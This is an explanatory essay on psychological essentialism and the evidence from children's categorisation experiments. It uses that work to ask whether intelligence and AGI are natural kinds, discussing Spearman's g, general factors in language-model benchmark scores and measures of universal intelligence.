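# Psychological essentialism and whether intelligence and agency are natural kinds

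## What psychological essentialism is and what the experiments show

Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that causes their visible features. Someone who thinks of tigers this way believes that something in every tiger makes it a tiger and gives it stripes. They would still consider a tiger born white a tiger and a dog painted with stripes a dog. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony named the tendency in *Psychological essentialism* (1989). Susan Gelman, a developmental psychologist at the University of Michigan, gathered the evidence for it in children in her book *The Essential Child* (2003).

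Philosophers also ask whether the categories themselves are natural kinds, meaning that they reflect how the world is organised and not only the interests of the people who classify. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, and the class of things that are both round and green is not one. Intelligence, agency and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to classify, and they matter in arguments about AI. Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. AGI is a disputed term for AI that can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks, usually at about human level. People easily treat each of the three as one hidden thing that a system either has or lacks. Each may be one thing, but the ease of thinking so is weak evidence, because people think this way about many categories, including some that have no hidden nature.

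### The essence placeholder

Hardly anyone who believes that tigers have an essence could say what it is. Medin and Ortony suggested that people "act as if their concepts contain essence placeholders", meaning that they believe an essence exists even if they can't specify it. For example, a goldsmith who had never heard of atoms could still be sure that real gold differs from a good imitation all the way through. When asked what a tiger's essence is, people tend to defer to zoologists or to future research (Rakoczy and Cacchione 2017). In *Childhood Essentialism*, her 2025 review of the field, Gelman adds that people take the essence to be internal, inherent and causally powerful, but know little else about it.

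An essence in this sense differs from a definition because it is supposed to cause the typical features of a category's members. Being the mother of somebody's parent makes a woman a grandmother by definition, but it doesn't cause typical features of grandmothers such as grey hair. In *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004), Gelman gives tiger DNA as an example of what an adult might believe a tiger's essence to be.

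Psychological essentialism is a claim about how people think. Gelman says explicitly that she is not making the metaphysical claim that categories really have essences. People can believe that a category has an essence even if it has none. In one survey she cites, most Americans agreed that two people of the same race will always be more alike genetically than two people of different races, which is false. The survey is good evidence that many people believe in racial essences, but it is not evidence that those essences exist.

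### The experiments

Nobody can name what fills the placeholder, so researchers have to infer the belief from other judgements. Gelman compares this to how astronomers detect an unseen planet from its pull on a nearby star. Children make the best test, because a four-year-old who expects hidden natures can't have learned the idea by studying genetics.

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether children infer an animal's traits from its category or its appearance. In one set of pictures, a child saw a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish", explained that this fish breathes underwater and this dolphin pops up to breathe, and asked which the shark does. Of the 59 four-year-olds who took part, 19 faced this conflict between category and appearance.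 Over 20 sets of pictures, they followed the category 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second group heard the shark called a "dolphin", so that name and appearance agreed, and 88% of their answers followed the shared name. A third group, who learned nothing about the other two animals, scored 53%, so the children had not known the answers beforehand. Adults who took a harder version followed the category 86% of the time.

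The drop from 88% to 68% shows that appearances still influence four-year-olds. The children also didn't extend every property by category. When Gelman and Markman asked a new group about properties such as weight, category answers fell to 49%. Of the 20 children in that condition, four still consistently followed category, four consistently followed appearance, and 12 showed no consistent pattern.

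The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky interprets results like these differently. He argues that a shared word is just another similarity between two pictures, a similarity in sound. He and his colleagues taught children two invented categories, ziblets and flurps, which differed in the ratio of an animal's buttons to its fingers. When the test left out the names, the children relied on appearance. Gelman replies that a button-to-finger ratio is a strange and difficult rule, and that children use categories once the categories are clear. *Perceptual to category transition* finds evidence for both sides and calls the conflict unresolved for now. In one of the 1986 conditions, however, the two pictures had different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and children still followed the category 63% of the time, which is evidence against an explanation based on sound alone.

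Frank Keil's transformation task, from his 1989 book *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development*, tests what children think it takes to turn one thing into another. Keil told children about a skunk that had been dyed and surgically altered to look like a raccoon. Preschoolers tended to say it was now a raccoon, while second-graders said it was a skunk that looked like a raccoon. Younger children do better when the two kinds differ more. By four or five, they deny that a porcupine made up to look like a cactus has become one.

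Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, suspected that the skunk task was too hard to reveal what preschoolers know. It makes a child choose between two identities, and it never changes the insides while leaving the outside alone. So they asked 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its blood and bones, or without its fur, and then asked whether it was still a dog and whether it could still bark and eat dog food. They asked similar questions about a turtle, an egg, a banana, a car, a book and a pencil.

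| Change to the object | Answers that it is no longer the same thing | Answers that it no longer works as before |
|---|---|---|
| Insides removed | 72% | 92% |
| Outsides removed | 35% | 29% |
| Object merely moved | 12% | 15% |

For containers like jars and refrigerators, the children correctly treated the contents as irrelevant. The result is clear, but it is weaker evidence for essentialism than it seems. The pattern held for the car as well as the dog, and a child can know that a car needs its motor without believing that the car has a hidden nature. Gelman and Wellman themselves say that insides and essences are different ideas.

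Their switched-at-birth task comes closer to testing essentialism. Fifty four-year-olds took part, 25 of them in the condition relevant here. These children heard about Edith, a newborn calf who went to live on a pig farm and never saw another cow. They then predicted whether she would grow up to moo or oink and whether her tail would be straight or curly. Most answers favoured the cow. To check whether the children were only reciting what goes with the word "cow", Gelman and Wellman asked a separate group of 12 what the newborn animals were already like. That group credited the babies with adult physical features, such as the straight tail, only 40% of the time, while the first group predicted them for the grown animal 67% of the time. Children apparently expected an animal to develop features it did not yet have, even when no animal around it had them.

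In a last version, the experimenter dropped the species name, took a seed "that came from an apple", planted it in a flowerpot among flowers, and asked what would come up. Older four-year-olds answered according to the seed's origin on an average of six questions out of seven. The younger ones averaged 4.17, no better than chance, but they weren't guessing, since seven of the 12 got everything or nearly everything right and the other five got nearly everything wrong. Gelman and Wellman suspect that those five didn't yet know what seeds are.

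Marjorie Rhodes and Gelman (2009) tested whether children think the boundaries between categories are fixed. They asked children whether Feppy, a character from far away, and all his friends could be right that a cat and a dog are the same kind of animal. A child who says no is treating the line between cats and dogs as a fact that doesn't depend on what a community believes. Rhodes and Gelman asked similar questions about human groups, and those answers depended on where the child lived. Belief in a fixed boundary between the genders was strong among young children in all the communities studied, then declined with age in urban American communities and stayed high in rural ones. Few of the youngest children essentialised race, and that belief grew with age only in the rural community.

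Gelman's review finds that this contrast holds more widely. Children in very different societies essentialise animals, but the human groups they essentialise vary from place to place. Language seems to be one of the cues for what to essentialise. Five- to seven-year-olds who heard that Rose "is a carrot-eater" expected her habit to last longer, and to be more likely to continue if her family tried to stop it, than children who heard that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Gelman thinks children use nouns to learn where to apply essentialism, but that nouns don't create it.

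### One belief or several

In her 2003 book Gelman split essentialism into six components:

- inductive potential (what is true of one member is probably true of the others);
- non-obvious properties;
- stability when appearances change;
- sharp boundaries;
- innateness;
- causal power.

The beliefs that make up essentialism don't always occur together. People essentialise "adolescent" even though everyone leaves that category, kinship terms such as "cousin" even though they apply by degrees, and gold even though it isn't born and so has no innate potential. In statistical studies of adults, at least two or three separate factors are needed to describe their essentialist beliefs. Children aged six to eight don't conclude that a trait can't change when they learn that it is inborn.

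Gelman still suspects that the components of essentialism share one underlying assumption, that certain categories exist in the world and people discover them. She also acknowledges that nobody has settled how many components there are. In practice, it's safer to ask which components someone believes about a given category than whether they "essentialise" it, since evidence that they believe one is only weak evidence that they believe the others.

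### Whether the children need essences at all

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks psychologists have read too much into these results. In *The essentialist aspect of naive theories* (2000), he argues that essentialism explains the children's inferences only because it includes the claim that children believe in causal laws connecting membership of a category to certain looks and behaviour. He proposes keeping these laws, which he calls K-laws (for "kind laws"), and dropping the essence. A K-law has the form "something about being a tiger causes stripes". A child can believe this without having a view on what that something is, or on whether it also causes tigers' fierceness. For example, a child who hears that Edith is a cow, and knows that something about being a cow causes mooing, predicts that Edith will moo.

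Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, including Gelman and Medin, replied on behalf of the essentialists in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts* (2001). They first cite the seed experiments, in which no one told the children which kind they were dealing with. This seems to be their weaker argument, because "a seed that came from an apple" comes very close to naming the kind, and someone who believes in K-laws could believe one about seeds and the plants they come from.

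The essentialists' better argument is that people expect one underlying thing to cause a category's several features in every member. K-laws don't require this, because they are compatible with almost any causal arrangement. One thing could cause a tiger's stripes and an unrelated thing its fierceness, or genes could produce the stripes in some tigers and diet in others. Adults do seem to expect a common cause. Once they know what causes objects' features, they prefer to group the objects by a shared underlying cause rather than a shared surface feature. In an experiment by Lee Brooks and Timothy Wood, people learned categories whose members had only a loose family resemblance and no defining feature, yet almost all of them insisted afterwards that there must have been one.

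Ahn and colleagues also challenge Strevens on which regularities count as laws. Hunters killed the dodos because dodos were slow, naive and tasty. That is a causal regularity about dodos, yet nobody thinks that being killed by hunters is part of what it is to be a dodo. To exclude it, a person needs some idea of what sort of cause belongs to an animal's nature, and Ahn and colleagues say this idea is already a belief in an essence.

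They concede that Strevens may have described an earlier stage. Gelman's 2004 review gives this some support. Children use categories for inference by age two, but no evidence of the switched-at-birth kind had been found in children under four. Overall, the experiments establish fairly firmly that preschoolers expect animals to have hidden similarities and inborn potential. It is a further claim that the youngest preschoolers imagine a single cause behind all this, and much of the direct evidence for it comes from adults.

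Even adults are not consistent about it. Barbara Malt (1994) found that people call swamp water "water" but do not call tea "water", although they estimate that tea contains more H2O (91%, against 69% for swamp water). Ahn and colleagues answer that "water" has a broad sense and a narrow one, so the word doesn't correspond exactly to the kind. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, a 2025 comparison of chemists and laypeople, treats this sort of flexibility as hard to reconcile with essentialism.

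The second objection comes partly from Keil himself. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) asked whether children who accept that a category is a real kind also assume that it has an essence. They told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented people, the Vawnsies. Some children heard biological facts, such as that Vawnsies have freckles on their feet. Others heard cultural facts, such as that Vawnsies think stones can come alive. Both groups came to see Vawnsies as a kind, agreeing 87% of the time that someone had a feature "because he's a Vawnsie". Noyes and Keil then used a switched-at-birth question, asking whether a Vawnsie baby raised by an American woman would have the Vawnsie features. Children who had heard biological facts said yes 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had heard cultural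 facts.

The four- and five-year-olds did not distinguish between the two sorts of fact. They expected the baby to inherit the features only 38% of the time, which is below chance, so they leaned towards upbringing. By six or seven, children did distinguish them. This pattern is awkward for essentialists, because if essentialism were the starting point, the youngest children should show the most of it.

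This result undermines the idea that a child who accepts a category as a kind automatically assumes it has an essence. Gelman had already separated the belief that a category is a richly structured kind from the belief that a hidden property makes it so, and she holds that children apply essentialism selectively. Noyes and Keil tested only one invented social group, and they allow that gender may be special. They also accept that children see animals as natural kinds, so the case of Edith the cow is mostly unaffected.

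### What makes a kind natural

So far, none of this addresses which categories are real. The encyclopedia entry *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2024) sets out the main positions, three of which are useful here.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that members of a natural kind share a hidden essence. This is a property, usually internal, that all members of the kind have and nothing else has. On their account, all water and only water is H2O, and this structure makes it water whether or not anyone has discovered it.

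Richard Boyd proposed a less demanding account of natural kinds. He defined a kind as a set of features that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, rather than by chance. A member can lack any one of these features.

The loosest account, often credited to W. V. Quine, counts any category that supports good scientific inference. Learning that something is both round and green tells you nothing else about it, since it might be an apple or a tennis ball. Learning that something is a dog tells you a great deal. Conventional categories can pass this test. In many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, even though marriage is a human invention. (Some philosophers, Nelson Goodman among them, deny that there are natural kinds at all. They then owe an explanation of why some categories work so much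 better than others.)

These accounts disagree about biological species such as tigers. A tiger may be albino, mute, dwarfed or three-legged, and no inner property beneath this variation is identical in every tiger. Biologists distinguish species as interbreeding populations, which vary and evolve. Tigers are therefore not a natural kind on the hidden-essence account. They are a very good example of one on Boyd's account, because they share anatomy, diet and ways of reproducing, and interbreeding and common descent keep those features together. This is why a zoologist who studies a few tigers can predict a lot about the next one.

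Some philosophers have used the psychology to argue against essences directly. Sarah-Jane Leslie (2013) argues that the case for metaphysical essentialism rests on intuitions about thought experiments, and that psychological essentialism produces those intuitions. If people would have these intuitions whether or not essences existed, the intuitions are poor evidence for essences. That seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to scientists, who can essentialise the things they study. But explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Preschoolers expect all gold to share something hidden, and they are right, because every gold atom has 79 protons. Many adults expect the same of races and are wrong. The expectation is half right for tigers, which share a real cluster of traits but no essence. The same disposition produces all three expectations, so its presence doesn't show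 whether a particular expectation is correct.

We can use four questions instead. They are a working tool put together for intelligence, AGI and agency, and do not come from any single author.

1. Do the features cluster? Things that have some of them should tend to have the others.
2. Does a common cause explain the clustering? The features might instead overlap in what they involve, or prop one another up.
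3. Is there a sharp boundary, or do things have the features to varying degrees?
4. Does the classification survive a change in how we measure or describe? If psychologists define attention as whatever one particular test of attention measures, the test cannot turn out to be wrong, and it tells them nothing about whether attention is a kind.

The accounts of natural kinds require different answers to these questions. If a kind must have a shared hidden essence, nearly all the answers must be yes. If a kind is a cluster of properties, it doesn't need a sharp boundary, or even a single common cause if some other mechanism holds the features together. If a kind is only a category that supports good inference, its features need to occur together reliably enough for prediction.

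The essentialist bias answers none of the four questions, because people's expectations about each go beyond the evidence. People expect features to cluster before anyone has measured them. Brooks and Wood's volunteers were sure that categories built without a single defining feature had one. People essentialise cousins, even though being a cousin is a matter of degree. Noyes and Keil changed older children's minds about whether a Vawnsie's nature was inborn just by changing which facts they mentioned.

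## Does a general factor show that intelligence is one thing?

According to *Illusory Essences* (Brick, Hood and colleagues, 2021), psychologists often treat words such as "attention" and "intelligence" as names of hidden causes. Saying that a girl solves puzzles quickly because she is intelligent explains little until somebody says what intelligence is and how it makes her faster.

Brick and colleagues take their examples from across psychology. Researchers spent decades looking for single genes behind traits that depend on hundreds or thousands of them. Others used several tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think, as if they all measured one thing, and only later found that people's scores on them hardly correlate. To avoid such mistakes, Brick and colleagues recommend that psychologists:

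- state openly what they know about mechanisms;
- consider explanations that depend on context as well as those that appeal to inner traits;
- test explicitly whether a phenomenon has a common cause;
- consider giving it an unfamiliar name, which brings fewer associations with it.

They say that nobody has validated these remedies yet. Their case also rests on examples they chose, so it can't show how often psychologists make the mistake, or how much of it comes from essentialism rather than an ordinary preference for simple theories. One example seems wrong. They say that even hydrogen is not unitary because its three isotopes have different properties, but all three have exactly one proton, which is what makes them hydrogen.

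Studies of the general public give more direct evidence. The psychologist Carol Dweck distinguishes people with an "entity theory" of intelligence, who think it is fixed, from people who think they can increase it. Thomas and Sarnecka (2015), in *Exploring the relation between people's theories of intelligence and beliefs about brain development*, gave 193 adults online the three standard statements that measure this, along with eight questions about whether intelligence is biological, present at birth, hard to change and influential throughout a person's life. People with a stronger entity theory essentialised intelligence more, and one score accounted for 40% of the variation in the other. Some of this overlap is built in, because both sets of questions ask whether intelligence can change. But Bastian and Haslam (2006), in *Psychological essentialism and stereotype endorsement*, found a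 similar link for human attributes in general, using separate measures of whether people think attributes are biological, discrete and informative.

In Thomas and Sarnecka's online survey, the average essentialism score was 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so people leaned only mildly towards essentialism. Children seem to lean further towards it, since Gelman, Heyman and Legare (2007) found that essentialist beliefs about psychological traits weaken with age. The online survey sampled the public, so it doesn't show whether psychologists or AI researchers think the same way.

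### What Spearman found

Intelligence has better support than most of the concepts that Brick and colleagues criticise, because psychologists checked whether its measures correlate. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, underlies it.

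To extract a general factor, a researcher starts with the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose there are five tests. The researcher puts them all on the same scale, so that each contributes one unit of variance (the spread in people's scores) and the total is five. A computer then finds the weighted combination of the five scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. If the tests are unrelated, no combination captures more than one unit in five, or 20%. If they agree perfectly, one combination captures everything. When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share is

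(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper models only the variance the tests share, but the two usually give similar results.

The statistical case for g is strong. The positive manifold has turned up in a great many sets of tests and, as Brick and colleagues note, in 31 non-Western countries. Reviewing this evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. He also cites a comparison of independently constructed test batteries whose general factors correlated above 0.95, so g doesn't depend much on which tests a psychologist uses. The general factor also predicts how far people go in education, how well they do in a wide range of jobs, and how healthy they are.

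So the features do cluster, and the cluster survives a change of test. It is much less clear that they have a common cause.

### A general factor without a general ability

The letter g can stand for a statistical summary of people's test scores or for a real mental capacity that produces those scores. Krakauer calls these psychometric g and psychological g. Few psychologists dispute the summary, but many dispute whether the capacity exists.

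The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a single underlying capacity. For example, the mind might contain 100 small elements that vary in strength from person to person, with strength in one unrelated to strength in another. Each test draws on 50 of these elements at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50. Any two tests share 25 elements on average. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test, so it averages 25/50, or 0.5.

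With five such tests, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60% of the variance. That is at the top of the usual range for real human tests, yet the model contains no general ability. With ten tests, there is usually no element that every test uses, and the first factor still accounts for 55% of the variance.

The model also reproduces the other evidence for g. The overall scores from two batteries of 20 tests each, with no test in common, would correlate at about 0.95, because each battery covers nearly the whole pool of elements. If doing a job well also draws on 50 elements at random, the overall score from just five tests would correlate with job performance at about 0.65. So neither the agreement between batteries nor g's success in predicting people's careers shows that g is a single capacity.

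This doesn't show that Thomson's model is true. Nobody has found the 100 elements, and real tests presumably don't draw on them at random. But a real common cause could produce the same correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tests, so collecting more correlations of this kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. Factor analysis is more useful as evidence against a common cause. If tests of a supposed single ability don't correlate, as happened with theory of mind, a common cause becomes doubtful.

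A general factor can also arise in other ways without a general ability. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the idea that abilities help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, and what she learns makes further reading and reasoning easier. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's. In their account, different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, and many tests require some of the same processes, such as those that control attention.

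To tell these accounts apart, researchers have to change something and see what else changes. Suppose people practise one ability, such as remembering lists of numbers, until they are much better at it. If Thomson is right, other tests should improve only if they use the elements that people practised. If mutualism is right, the gain should spread gradually to abilities that memory helps to develop. If g is a common cause, practice that improved only memory should leave other scores unchanged, while anything that raised g should improve all of them, especially on the tests that depend most on g.

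So we wouldn't learn much from a failure to transfer, because a common cause and a narrow overlap both allow it. We would learn more from a broad improvement, particularly if it appeared at once and in proportion to how strongly each test reflects g.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis on AI models instead of people, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of mental tests. In an early study from 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor across 591 language models. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a stronger factor in newer data. Krakauer found an even stronger one using five benchmarks,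 which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance taken by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same models, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

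These shares are higher than the usual 40–60% for people, but that doesn't mean AI models are more generally intelligent than people, or that their intelligence is more unified. One reason the shares are so high is that later models are better at nearly everything. If psychologists gave the same tests to a group of children aged five to fifteen, they would find a very large general factor, mostly because of the children's differences in age. When Krakauer estimated the trend in each benchmark's scores over time and measured how far each model was above or below it, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of the factor.

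Shared training data could explain some of the rest. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, so models may do well on the same benchmarks because they learned from the same material. Laboratories also optimise for the benchmarks people will judge them by. If a laboratory works on all the popular benchmarks at once, the scores will rise together whether or not the abilities behind them are connected. Neither problem has a close equivalent in ordinary human testing.

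Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for each model's number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the extracted factors explained.

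That conclusion seems too strong. Size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor. The factor broke up into three when Kearns rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the range, and it did so in almost the same way whether or not the analysis included size. Whether these models appear to have one main ability or three therefore depends partly on the scale, which is a reason not to treat either answer as a fact about the models.

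Even if model size explained the whole general factor, it would be odd to say that size is intelligence. Size would be a common cause of the scores, but developers choose it when they build a model. Good nutrition might likewise raise all of a child's test scores, and nobody would say that nutrition is intelligence.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Haznitrama and colleagues see their 75% partly as a sign that current benchmarks are redundant. They tested up to ten models on an image version of Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle that psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning, and scores barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). But a score combining this puzzle with their two other psychological tests correlated with that average at 0.86, so the general factor isn't confined to the usual benchmarks.

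Krakauer claims that the general factor has been getting weaker. On four benchmarks, excluding advanced science, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% for the next six months and to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the 64% comes from only four models, too few to run Krakauer's significance test. The result is firmer on all five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, though each figure comes from only seven models.

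Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories building more specialised models, which may be right, but the tests were also becoming too easy. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models score near the top of a test, chance accounts for more of the difference between them and correlations tend to drop. Krakauer also suggests that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. He found that the leftover scores correlate at −0.24 on average, but removing the factor from five benchmarks that contribute about equally forces that average to be around −0.25. Some pairs still correlated positively, competition mathematics with advanced science and school arithmetic with programming, which is more informative because it suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general factor.

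Experiments on AI models could eventually provide better evidence about whether intelligence is one thing than a general factor computed from published scores. Developers can train a copy of a model on one skill and measure how all its other skills change, with much more control than anyone has over a child's education. Kearns suggests also altering the internal circuits that researchers have linked to a capability.

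### Whether intelligence has to be a kind

In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), the philosopher Davide Serpico thinks that psychology can do without treating intelligence as a kind. He first distinguishes intelligence, IQ scores and g, which people often confuse. Two people with the same low IQ need not share an inner nature, because their scores can have entirely different causes. One may have phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the developing brain unless the person follows a special diet, while the other may have had a head injury or very little schooling. They may also be good and bad at different things.

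Serpico then tries out Boyd's property-cluster account, which allows this sort of variation. The properties are performances on different tests and the mental processes behind them, and g is the mechanism that holds them together. He finds this more promising than treating intelligence as a single quantity like height, but it works only if g is a real mechanism, and correlations can't establish that. If it isn't, he says, IQ is a mere set of properties, and researchers would do better to study specific processes such as working memory. He compares intelligence to the speed at which animals escape from predators. Biologists can rank animals by escape speed, but they would learn more by looking for genes that affect the traits behind it than by looking for genes for escape speed itself.

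The best reply to Serpico is that, as he acknowledges, Boyd doesn't require the mechanism to be a single cause or to lie underneath the properties, so mutualism would qualify. If vocabulary, memory and reasoning strengthen one another as a child grows up, then something real keeps them together, and intelligence could be a natural kind in Boyd's sense even if g is only a summary. Serpico moves too quickly from "g is not a mechanism" to "there is no mechanism". This reply works less well for Thomson's model, in which scores correlate only because the tests overlap in what they measure. Even then, an IQ score would support useful predictions, which is enough for intelligence to count as a natural kind on the loosest account.

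Another difficulty is that kinds usually have members, while intelligence comes in degrees. Temperature and height are real without being kinds, and g could be real in the same way. Someone can believe in a general mental capacity without believing that intelligent things form a class with a boundary.

The reply from mutualism also suits people better than AI models. Children everywhere grow up over many years, which gives their abilities time to support one another. Developers can change a model's training data, size and methods from one release to the next, and they can improve its ability to write code without improving its ability to interpret images. If abilities cluster in today's models because laboratories build them in similar ways, they could stop clustering when laboratories' methods diverge.

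## Is artificial general intelligence one threshold or many abilities?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject what they call the linear model, the common description of AI progress as movement up a single scale. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task, is at the bottom of this scale. AGI, roughly level with people, is higher, and superintelligence, which far exceeds people at almost everything, is at the top.

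A scale, such as height, doesn't by itself imply an essence, but the linear model encourages two essentialist assumptions. People ask when AGI will arrive, as though a system will cross a sharp boundary on a particular day. They also expect a system that succeeds at one hard task to succeed at others, because they take its success as a sign of how far up the scale it is.

A machine's success at one task can mislead people about how general its intelligence is. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else, even though people used to treat mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term AGI became popular among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue were too narrow.

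The term "AGI" began as the name of a goal, and people have defined that goal differently. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed a series of levels. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even their 2025 update rated AI as "emerging" AGI and not yet "competent", which means better than the median skilled person.

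### A measure for every agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious attempt at a unified concept in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
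- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

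Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent follows this principle, so the measure should score it higher for doing so.

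Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter say that the difference between reasonable languages is small, but that difference is measured in bits, and a language that shortened one environment's description by 10 bits would make that environment count about a thousand times as much.

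The measure gives every agent a single number, even if intelligence has no essence and is not a single thing. It has no threshold, places no limits on how an agent works inside, and does not depend on success in one environment predicting success in another.

### General or universal

In December 2025 the AI researchers Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise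 to some degree, but said that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that brains and today's large AI models come close to this.

Hassabis is right that a system can be broad without being good at everything. His appeal to what a system could learn in principle is weaker, because an ordinary laptop can also run any program if it has enough time and memory. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that a machine that can imitate every other machine usually does so much more slowly, which could make it much less intelligent. Hassabis has better evidence in the fact that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess, science and the 747. LeCun could accept all of this and still point to many things that human brains do badly. The two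 men seem to disagree mainly about how much breadth the word "general" requires.

In a commentary published in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they first set aside requirements that individual people don't meet, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every task. They then consider increasingly demanding evidence, and judge that models could already hold an adequate conversation, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. Models had not yet made revolutionary scientific discoveries, but very few people do. The case has since become stronger, as OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

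Chen and colleagues don't rely on an essence either. They say any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and that we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. Boyd's property clusters also have clear cases without an exact boundary.

The argument from test results to general competence could rely on an essentialist assumption. Its proponents point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That's true, but we already know that people's abilities tend to go together, so we can infer a lot about what else a person can do from a few exam results. We can infer less about an AI model from the same results unless its abilities go together in a similar way.

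In another comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence, so it matters how a system produces them. For many practical purposes it doesn't matter, because a system that could do nearly every cognitive task would change the world in much the same way however it worked. But nobody can test every task, and knowing how a system works helps to predict how it will do on the untested ones.

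### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Unlike Legg and Hutter, they argue that a system's results can't be added up, because there is no natural list of goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. If one model of intelligence gives a system a certain score, another model that is about as plausible will give it a very different one.

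Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that we don't see in people. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Some critics conclude that the classifier has understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. They also argue that a high IQ score doesn't show that a language model is broadly capable, because IQ tests at best track wider abilities in humans.

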